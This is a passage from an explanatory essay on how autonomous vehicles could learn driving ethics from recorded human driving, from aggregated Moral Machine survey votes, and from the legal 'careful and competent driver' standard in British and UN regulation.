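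Predictability does not always favour copying human drivers, though. Reed and colleagues point out that if people come to expect AVs to stop at every red light, an AV that fails to stop is unpredictable. The predictability argument for copying is strongest while AVs are a small minority and other drivers expect them to behave like everyone else.

Recordings also contain unwritten courtesies. A driver waiting to turn left across heavy traffic often gets to go because an oncoming driver slows slightly. A car that cannot recognise this signal may wait until the road is empty, which might never happen in congestion. By copying people, a car can learn to accept such offers and to make them.

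People also break rules for good reasons. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 AV experts a video of an AV behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty. Only one expert, a specialist in AV law, said that the car should stay behind. Several said it should pass, partly because a car that follows closely for a long time can distress the cyclist. Others only predicted what would happen, so the other 17 did not all favour passing. The passenger in the scenario had an important meeting to get to, which may have made waiting seem worse.

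According to one of the experts, passing would be legal in Britain if the cyclist was going slower than 10 mph. British drivers may also have good reason to mount the pavement. Reed and colleagues report that when the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on AVs, most respondents thought an AV could do so as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an ambulance or fire engine through, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. The list of driving decisions that NVIDIA used to label data for *Alpamayo-R1* already includes one form of rule-bending, a brief, intentional crossing of a lane line to leave more room around a hazard.

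### What else the logs contain

The same recordings show people speeding, which Reed and colleagues describe as commonplace. A model trained to minimise average error will learn to speed wherever most of the recorded drivers did. It cannot learn from the movements alone that crossing a line to protect a cyclist is sensible and that doing 38 in a 30 zone is not.

Regulators may object if an AV learns to make rolling stops, in which a driver slows at a stop sign without fully stopping. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, much as a human driver might. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, still treated it as a safety defect, and Tesla disabled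 the feature with a software update. The example is imperfect because Tesla had deliberately programmed the behaviour and a human driver had to supervise the system, but an AV that learned the habit from recordings would be breaking the same law.

Whether drivers yield may also depend on the pedestrian's race. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks*, had three Black and three white men approach a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. Observers counted the cars that passed before one yielded. Over 88 trials, twice as many cars passed the Black men, who waited 32% longer on average. Coughenour, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, ran a similar experiment in Las Vegas with one Black and one white woman. In a high-income neighbourhood, drivers were less likely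 to yield to the Black woman even after she had stepped into their half of the road. With so few pedestrians, other individual differences, such as how confidently each person walked, could explain part of these results, although the two studies agree.

Whether an AV could inherit this bias depends on what information its software receives. Waymo's research model represents a pedestrian as a moving box with a position, speed and size. It could learn that drivers often fail to yield, but it has no direct information about race and would tend to treat Black and white pedestrians in the same position alike. A system trained on camera images receives that information. If the drivers it learned from yielded less often to Black pedestrians, reproducing the difference would reduce its training error. This does not show that any AV on the road behaves this way, but a developer who trains on images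 needs to test for the bias, because a system could score well on imitation while reproducing it.

### Why emergencies come out worst

Baniodeh and colleagues note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the data. A situation that occurs in one training example per million would appear about 541 times in their dataset. Each half-minute segment yields about nine overlapping examples, so the 541 examples could come from only about sixty separate events. The model could handle all 541 badly without much effect on its average error.

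If a car trained on recorded driving drifts slightly from the path a person would have taken, it reaches a position less like those in the recordings. Its next prediction is then less reliable, and the errors can build up. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover.

More data and computing power help. Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulation kept falling as they trained larger models on more examples. But *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a smaller imitation model stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes, while a model trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions. NVIDIA describes imitation-trained systems as still brittle in rare, dangerous situations. In simulation, its additions to basic imitation training cut close encounters by 25% compared with a version that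 learned only trajectories.

People handle emergencies poorly, so even unlimited recordings of them would be a flawed source of rules. In the simulator studies, many drivers under time pressure made mistakes that a car should not copy. Everyday recordings are therefore most useful for merging, yielding and overtaking, and least useful for the unavoidable collisions that the debate over AV ethics began with.

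### Filters, rules and reasons

The simplest remedy is to select whose driving the system copies. To maintain quality, Waymo's researchers used only safety drivers. Selecting drivers requires a prior idea of good driving, such as the law's careful and competent driver, so the recordings can no longer be the only source of the standard. Selection also makes near-misses and recoveries even rarer in the recordings. It is expensive too, and developers have a reason to relax it, because Baniodeh and colleagues found that a model learned as much from ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of demonstrations. Learning from passing traffic would bring back the habits of unselected drivers.

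Another option, which Reed and colleagues favour, is a hybrid in which learning handles routine control and rules written by humans keep it within limits. However, an absolute ban on crossing solid lines would leave the car stuck behind the cyclist, so the rules need written exceptions, and people disagree about them. Some respondents to the Law Commission feared that any tolerance for speeding would become the new speed limit. In a later British project, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (*Self-driving but guided by people*, 2023) found that workshop participants wanted AVs always to obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury.

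Developers can also train a driving program without human demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues used self-play, in which copies of the same program drive on shared simulated roads and learn from the results. The training covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres and included many collisions and recoveries. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a system trained in a similar way that already drives a small fleet of real vehicles, with recordings supplying only the starting scenes and destinations. A program trained by self-play doesn't copy human drivers' bad habits or their courtesies, but it still needs a score to aim for. Xiong and colleagues' score adds up terms for collisions, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules, and they varied the weights at random so that one program could drive in many styles. Someone still has to choose the weights for a real car, a choice that copying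 people seemed to avoid.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses human data to determine when a car needs a new trajectory, so the planner does not have to copy any particular driver. The software scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three parties and requests a new trajectory from the planner if any score falls below 0.7. The policymaker's score drops when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's drops when the car comes within 8 metres, and drops further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds. The driver's drops after the car spends more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The researchers based these limits on studies of how cyclists and drivers react.

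In a simulation, an ordinary controller followed a cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervision added, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then became more likely to enter the oncoming lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds. All three scores returned to 1 once the car was back in its lane.

The demonstration has weaknesses. The driver's impatience triggered the overtaking, which temporarily lowered the cyclist's and the policymaker's scores. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their software can detect a conflict between people's reasons but cannot decide how to resolve it, and that its thresholds do not capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or a blind hill. The formulas also allow a solution that seems unintended. The driver's score counts only time spent within 12 metres of the cyclist,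 so a car that dropped back to 13 metres and followed indefinitely would score a perfect 1 with all three parties, even though its passenger would be late.

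## Aggregating what the public says the car should do

Traffic recordings show how drivers treat cyclists and pedestrians, but not what cyclists and pedestrians think of it. Surveys can include all road users, and they record people's judgements rather than their behaviour. Some researchers have treated respondents as voters and combined millions of answers into a single decision rule.

### Why hold a vote

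Philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing on a set that an engineer could program. In work on fairness in machine learning, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues suggested that when nobody can supply the true principles, designers must use an approximation that society agrees on. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) asks how society can agree on one when even ethicists cannot, and proposes voting because it produces a decision without requiring agreement.

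They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views may work better than following any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This applies to mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most voters share a prejudice, the average will contain it too.

Another argument, made by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, is that even if ethicists agreed on how AVs should handle dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to switch to AVs. This argument doesn't require the public to be right, but it only supports finding out what people will accept, not letting them decide.

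Noothigattu and colleagues propose that the car use the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

### The Moral Machine

The votes came from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. Each dilemma shows an AV whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another, with one to five characters in each group. Visitors say which the car should do. The 20 possible characters include a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

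A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six attributes twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varies three more attributes at random in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many to show one person. But because the software varies the attributes at random, researchers can pool everyone's answers and estimate the effect of each attribute separately.

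The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely participants were to spare a group with that attribute than a group with the opposite one, averaged over everything else. The difference in probability between young and elderly characters was 0.49. Every age dilemma had a younger group and an older one, so this means participants spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, which means participants chose to stay on course about 53% of the time.

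Participants had even stronger preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Six preferences were weaker than the one based on age, in descending order: people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course. This ranking partly reflects the design, because the site almost always set young against old and men against women, and offered no option of treating them equally. Awad and colleagues expect that adding enough dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase those of legality, passenger status and inaction. The figure for age therefore describes choices in which age is the main visible difference between the groups.

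Averaging responses does not remove prejudices that participants share, as the results for individual characters show. The probability that participants would spare a lone girl was 0.15 higher than for a lone adult, while the probability for a cat was 0.16 lower. The criminal ranked above the cat but below the dog, so a car that followed this ranking would protect a dog ahead of a person with a criminal record, if it could tell that the person had one. Awad and colleagues state that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

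The public also disagreed with Germany's ethics commission about age. The public and the commission both put humans before animals, and the commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. But the commission prohibited any distinction by age, while the four characters that participants spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Awad and colleagues do not conclude that governments should let cars favour children, but they warn that a government that refuses to allow this will have to explain itself when an AV has to choose whom to spare and kills a child.

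### Who answered, and from where

Visitors chose to take part, and 492,921 of them filled in a survey about themselves. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, gender, income and education. The effects changed little, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. None of the personal characteristics they examined reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

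This is reassuring about the traits the survey measured, but reweighting assumes that a young woman who visited the site resembles other young women with the same income and education. People who seek out a website about self-driving cars may differ from others in their demographic group in ways that a census does not record.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar patterns across the nine attributes. Three clusters emerged:

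- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

Preferences for sparing younger and higher-status characters were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. All three clusters favoured sparing people who were crossing legally to about the same extent.

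*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries on a scale from 0 (the weakest preference among 117 countries) to 1 (the strongest).

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

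Japan's 0.00 means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117 countries, not that its participants were indifferent to how many people were saved. Most countries agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength. Strength matters in a voting system because it determines which preference prevails when two conflict, such as saving more people and saving younger ones.

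Some of the differences follow social conditions. Participants in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare higher-status characters, with a rank correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. Someone who considers that inequality unjust would have little reason to want cars to reproduce it.

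Researchers must also decide how much weight to give each country. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues considered leaving the responses unweighted, weighting every country equally, and weighting countries by population, and they found each option defensible but open to criticism. The voting system weights every respondent equally, so the countries with the most respondents have the most influence.

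### From answers to a rule

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that collects comparisons, learns a model of each voter, summarises all the voters in one model, and uses that model to choose. They collected 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine, or about 14 each.

The model of a voter's preferences describes each group of possible victims by 23 features. Twenty count the characters of each type, one gives the total number of characters, and the other two record whether the group is in the car or on the road and whether it is crossing legally. The computer estimates a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of a group's features is the utility that the voter attaches to sparing that group.

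People do not always answer consistently, so the researchers use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which a voter's utility for an option varies at random around a central value. The variation follows a bell curve, and the value at its peak is the modal utility. When a voter compares two groups,

probability of sparing group 1 = Φ(modal utility of group 1 − modal utility of group 2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The curve closely resembles the one in the Osnabrück value-of-life model, but here each voter has a separate set of weights. The computer searches for the weights that make each voter's answers most probable.

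A car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million individual voters' models, so the researchers combine them beforehand into a single preference model, called a summary model. In this system, each weight in the summary model is the average of all the voters' weights for that feature. The car uses the summary model to calculate the modal utility of every available option and takes the option with the highest.

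### Why the voting rule stops mattering

That last step does not look like an election, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it gives the result of one. This is useful because voting rules often disagree. Suppose 100 people rank three manoeuvres:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Left | Straight | Right |
| 35 | Right | Straight | Left |
| 25 | Straight | Right | Left |

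Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, left wins with 40 votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Straight then wins with 125 points, against 95 for right and 80 for left. The designer's choice of voting rule would therefore determine the outcome.

The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that puts A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B exchanged. This is a very demanding condition. In the example, 40 people rank left, straight, right and nobody ranks straight, left, right, which favours left. But 35 people rank right, straight, left and nobody ranks right, left, straight, which favours straight, so neither option swap-dominates the other.

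In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, by contrast, the option with the higher modal utility always swap-dominates the other. It follows that, in any finite set of options, the one with the highest modal utility wins or ties under any voting rule that meets three conditions (Theorem 4.1). The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make an option lose because voters moved it up their rankings. Plurality, the Borda count and most other common rules qualify. Under the Borda count, the car's choices are also consistent, meaning that its choice stays the same if a losing option turns out to be unavailable.

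The theorem is correct, but it applies only after a model has summarised the voters, and that summary removes the kind of division that makes voting rules disagree. A Thurstone-Mosteller model has one bell curve for each option and no separate camps, so it cannot represent the 100 voters above. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent voters more accurately, but the theorem would not cover a mixture, and the question of how to combine the models would return.

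### Three voters and their average

Averaging voters' weights can also overrule a majority. Suppose a car must hit either two jaywalkers or one pedestrian crossing legally, and only two features matter: the number of lives and whether the crossing is lawful. Sparing the jaywalkers is worth twice a voter's weight on life, while sparing the pedestrian is worth the weight on life plus the weight on lawfulness.

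| | Weight per life | Weight on lawfulness | Two jaywalkers | One lawful pedestrian | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **2.0** | 1.2 | Jaywalkers |
| Voter B | 0.8 | 0.4 | **1.6** | 1.2 | Jaywalkers |
| Voter C | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | **1.6** | Pedestrian |
| Summary model | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.27 | **1.33** | Pedestrian |

A, B and C would vote two to one to spare the jaywalkers, but the summary model spares the pedestrian. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that every qualifying voting rule would agree with the summary model if the model's preferences were the votes, but the guarantee does not cover an election in which A, B and C vote.

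The result is the same if we allow for the voters' inconsistency. In their models, A would spare the jaywalkers 79% of the time, B 66% and C 8%, an average of 50.8%, compared with 47% in the summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues would ideally have matched the average of the voters' choices, but found no straightforward way to calculate the best weights for that, so they averaged utilities instead.

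C's larger weights don't justify giving C more influence, because they don't measure how much C cares. The model assumes the same amount of random variation for everyone, so a person who answers very consistently gets large weights, whether or not they feel strongly. With 14 answers and 23 features, the computer can often find weights that reproduce every answer a voter gave. Doubling those weights makes the answers more probable, so the method as described has no best solution in such cases. The size of the weights then depends on where the calculation stops, which could partly determine the voter's influence on the average. Averaging can also give a group too little influence. Feffer and Heidari (2023) found in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that a minority group wins less than its proportionate share of disputes.

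### What the accuracy figures measure

Cases like the three-voter example seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the voters' individual models on 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

Both sides of this comparison come from the same fitted models, so the figures do not show that the system chooses what the public would choose. If those models misrepresent the voters, the summary can match the models perfectly and still be wrong about the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not test this step on the real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would collectively choose in a new case.

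They did test it with 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The real data have slightly more features and only about 14 comparisons per voter, so individual models are probably poor. A larger electorate helps because some errors cancel out. Doubling the simulated voters to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. But the simulated voters answered exactly as the model assumes, and real people may not.

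Both problems have partial remedies. Kim and colleagues later assumed that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. This improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. Some of the voting system's developers also used it to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh. Their voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. Models built from these answers predicted individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A small group of informed people who will live with the decision may therefore be a better source of rules than a million passing visitors, although someone has to select the group.

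### Training a car on people's comparisons

Recent work uses people's comparisons directly to train the driving program. In Mbrice and colleagues' study, scores learned from two raters' comparisons made up 70% of the training reward, and built-in safety terms made up the rest. This removes the need for a voting rule, but a single scoring model doesn't represent each rater's views separately, so nobody can inspect how their disagreements were resolved.

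The study also shows how hard it is to define success without an agreed ethical standard. The researchers judged the program by its agreement with a written rule that always minimises casualties. If no ethical ground truth exists, as Noothigattu and colleagues argue, departing from that rule is not necessarily a mistake. A better test would be whether the program predicts the raters' choices in new scenarios, but Mbrice and colleagues do not report such a test. Without it, their conclusion that such training teaches a system ethics as people live it is hard to support.

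Researchers now also use the Moral Machine's averages to evaluate other AI systems. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, scored 75 language-model configurations by how closely their choices matched those averages.

### What the Moral Machine's creators want it for

Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, who helped create the Moral Machine, also worked on the voting system. The Moral Machine team has since claimed much less for its data. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, team members write that nobody should translate the answers directly into policy or have engineers code them into cars. They call the role of crowdsourcing "modest yet valuable".

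Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) argue in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that experts should make the rules, but should know what the public thinks when they do. The experts can then prepare to justify any departure from public opinion, and can use it to break the tie when they disagree among themselves. The Behavioral Scientist article gives the example of the German commission, which accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The public's preference for saving more people could help settle which principle should prevail. Experts who followed the public on numbers but not on age would still need a reason from outside the survey for treating the two differently.

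The public's reaction to a rule is also hard to predict. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in the Netherlands and Singapore would welcome a rule favouring lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, but that it might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain, where the preference for lawful pedestrians was weaker. But participants in every country favoured lawful pedestrians, so a weaker preference doesn't mean that people oppose the rule.

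The 2020 article also answers common criticisms of the dilemmas, including the objection that survey answers do not predict what people would do in a real crash. Awad and colleagues reply that they are not trying to predict it. A car can do what people think best from an armchair and need not copy a stressed driver's reflexes. This is a good reason to prefer people's judgements to their conduct in emergencies, since many simulator participants made mistakes under time pressure. But it does not show that people think carefully when they judge a cartoon dilemma.

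Other critics say the scenarios are too simple and too unlikely. Awad and colleagues reply that simple cases isolate the effect of each attribute, and that even a single real case could badly damage public trust. They left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely because participants would have used it to avoid the hard choice. They accept that the answers alone are not enough to program a car.

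They also describe a problem that the dilemmas leave open. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One AV program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs kill 20 people, so a preference for saving more lives does not decide between them. The closest Moral Machine result is respondents' preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was the second weakest of the nine preferences and changed most when the researchers reweighted the American sample. Choices about clearance and speed can produce this kind of difference over millions of journeys, even if no car ever faces a dilemma.

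For such choices, it may be more useful to ask people what they would accept than to ask for a single winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops voting methods that produce a set of acceptable options, which may include all of them or none. In the simplest version, an option passes if a fixed share of voters approve of it. Suppose 95% of people accept an AV passing a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, 70% accept 1.2 metres and 35% accept 1 metre. A 50% threshold would allow the car to pass at 1.2 metres or more, and its planner could choose within that range according to traffic. A 90% threshold would require the car to leave 1.5 metres or wait, so someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. Simple approval counts can also overlook a united minority with strong objections, so the paper develops other methods that let such a group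 block an option.

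## Holding the car to the standard of a careful and competent driver

Lawmakers already have a standard for judging drivers that requires no traffic recordings or votes. British courts compare a driver's conduct with what a careful and competent driver would have done, and regulators in Britain and at the United Nations now apply the same test to AVs. This driver is imaginary and better than average, and an AV must drive at least as well.

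### From negligence law to the UN rules

The approach goes back to the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. English courts judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done, and the defendant's own limitations usually make no difference. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Criminal law similarly defines driving as careless, under the Road Traffic Act 1988, if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Driving is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver.

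Common practice does not settle what this standard requires. If nearly everyone on a road is speeding, nearly everyone falls short of it, so a regulator who uses it need not accept the bad habits found in recorded driving. But courts apply the standard case by case and have never turned it into a list of manoeuvres. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a British call for evidence, a few respondents pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and therefore none for careful and competent driving.

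On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving. Both require an AV to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is legally binding in places where authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a shared technical standard for a second group of countries that includes Canada, China and the United States. It becomes enforceable only when a country writes it into its own law.

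Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified them on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so. This is later than the estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, the participating countries established GTR No. 26 in June, but each still has to make its own rules.

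According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, both texts rely less on tests with a pass mark than on how a company manages safety, monitoring after sale, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its car matches an imaginary driver, and an official has to decide whether the argument succeeds. Countries are still working out how to do this, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that experts held a first workshop on it on 15 October.

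### Three standards that Britain considered

Before Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, two official law-reform bodies, one for England and Wales and one for Scotland, spent four years reviewing the subject. These Law Commissions put forward three possible standards for an AV:

1. no less safe than a competent and careful human driver
2. no less safe than a human driver who is never to blame for a crash
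3. safer overall than the average human driver

Suppose a driver pulls out of a side road without looking, and an AV with right of way hits the car. The AV was not at fault, so it meets the second standard. It may still fail the first, because a careful driver might have noticed the other car edging forward and slowed down. The third standard is based only on the overall total, so an AV could meet it by preventing many motorway crashes while hitting more cyclists than human drivers do.

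The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026) reports that everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that a government minister set the standard. The previous government proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents to a later consultation supported and 39% opposed.

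The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that AVs are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Secretary of State for Transport must take particular account of the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

The draft statement in the consultation has ten principles. Most of them come from five themes that the department found in people's descriptions of good driving:

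- vehicle control
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

The tenth principle affects developers who train AVs on recorded driving or compare them with human drivers. Their data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following traffic rules. Developers would thus use the standard of an imaginary driver to select data from real ones, although a driver can meet all three conditions and still pass cyclists too closely.

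The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because early deployments will be too small to show whether an AV has met it. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo et al., 2023) cites an estimate, based on German figures for fatal accidents, that a developer would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove that an AV is about twice as safe as human-driven vehicles. The distance would be even longer if the comparison included only careful drivers, because they have fatal accidents less often.

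### Equal to a careful driver, or better?

The Act allows ministers to require more than the careful and competent standard, but the draft statement does not. Respondents to the call for evidence gave three main reasons for requiring more. Some thought the standard was not high even for humans, and adopting it implied accepting the current number of deaths. Others argued that an AV never gets tired or distracted and can detect more than a person, so matching a person is unambitious. The third reason was that the public may reject AVs unless they are much safer than human drivers.

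Supporters of the equal standard replied that it is already above the level of average driving, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or impatient. They also expected a stricter standard to raise costs and delay AVs, which would postpone any reduction in injuries. One respondent worried that a stricter standard could produce AVs that other drivers find too cautious.

The argument about delay depends on how long the delay would be and how much safer it would make the cars. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious injuries a year on the journeys that AVs could take over. AVs that meet the equal standard would cut this to 50 immediately, while AVs that meet a stricter standard would cut it to 30 but arrive two years later. The delay would cause 100 extra injuries, and the stricter standard would then prevent 20 a year, so it would take five more years to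 make up for the delay. A government could also begin with the equal standard and raise it as the technology improves. Some respondents suggested reassessing the standard regularly, which would avoid much of the trade-off if ministers followed through.

The department also argues, less convincingly, that nobody has defined a standard higher than careful and competent, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for the higher standard also appeared in their descriptions of the lower one. But it concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses either, so if vagueness is a reason to reject the higher standard, it is also a reason to reject the chosen one. The better argument is that the UN rules already use the careful and competent driver as their standard, so a stricter British rule would require developers to meet two standards.

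### What people think the phrase means

The British government also commissioned research into how the public understands the standard. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Participants discussed road safety, questioned an expert and judged driving scenarios.

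| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for AVs? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

The sample was small and did not represent the whole population. Many participants first took the phrase to describe an average driver, and support grew partly because the researchers showed them a diagram presenting it as a "golden standard" well above average. The research report concludes that the standard should mean only the very best drivers, while the consultation says only that a careful and competent driver is better than average. People who accepted the stricter standard may not accept the weaker one.

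The participants' estimates varied just as widely. In the Stirling workshop for non-drivers, some thought that AVs should be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent. Most participants who drove thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. In the Leicester workshop for non-drivers, nobody thought so, and people described drivers who were impatient to get ahead of them. Non-drivers depend on other people driving carefully, so a standard based only on drivers' opinions could be too low for them.

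Participants found it much easier to list behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying the rules and being considerate to others. Some of the Leicester drivers proposed adding "considerate" to the standard. When the researchers described a collision, participants rarely accepted any excuse and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. This could make the test circular, because any crash would be taken as proof that the driver was not careful enough. Regulators therefore need a way to decide in advance which crashes such a driver could have prevented.

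### Finding a real person who fits

One solution is to identify real people who meet the standard. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering this for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for the driver on motorways. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for examiners at the CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. British agencies have similarly adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess AVs. One participant in the Leicester workshops, a driving instructor for 22 years, also thought that an AV should match an experienced instructor.

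The Dutch definition makes the reference person much more concrete, because an authority can find people who qualify, watch them drive and measure the gaps they leave. The definition also shifts the choice of reference person to whoever sets the entry requirements for examiners, presumably without AVs in mind.

This method works best for ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues point out that routine situations show how people typically drive, and only critical ones show the best they can do. A good driver may overtake cyclists for years without having to respond to a car that cuts in a few metres ahead. To learn how such drivers respond in emergencies, researchers have to stage emergencies on a track, find rare recordings of them or model the drivers' responses.

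### Turning the driver into a formula

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, uses models of a human driver to determine which crashes a system should avoid. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, engineers generate many scenarios from the range of speeds and gaps that a vehicle might reasonably encounter, then run a simulated reference driver through each one. If the reference driver avoids a crash, the scenario is preventable and the automated system should avoid the crash as well. If the reference driver crashes, the scenario is unpreventable and the system only has to make the collision less severe.

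The regulation now contains two such drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how each responds to a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches for | The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two cars' predicted paths lead to a collision |
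| Response | Full braking, or none | Braking in proportion to the danger |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² as a precaution, 6 m/s² in an emergency |
| Steering | None | None |

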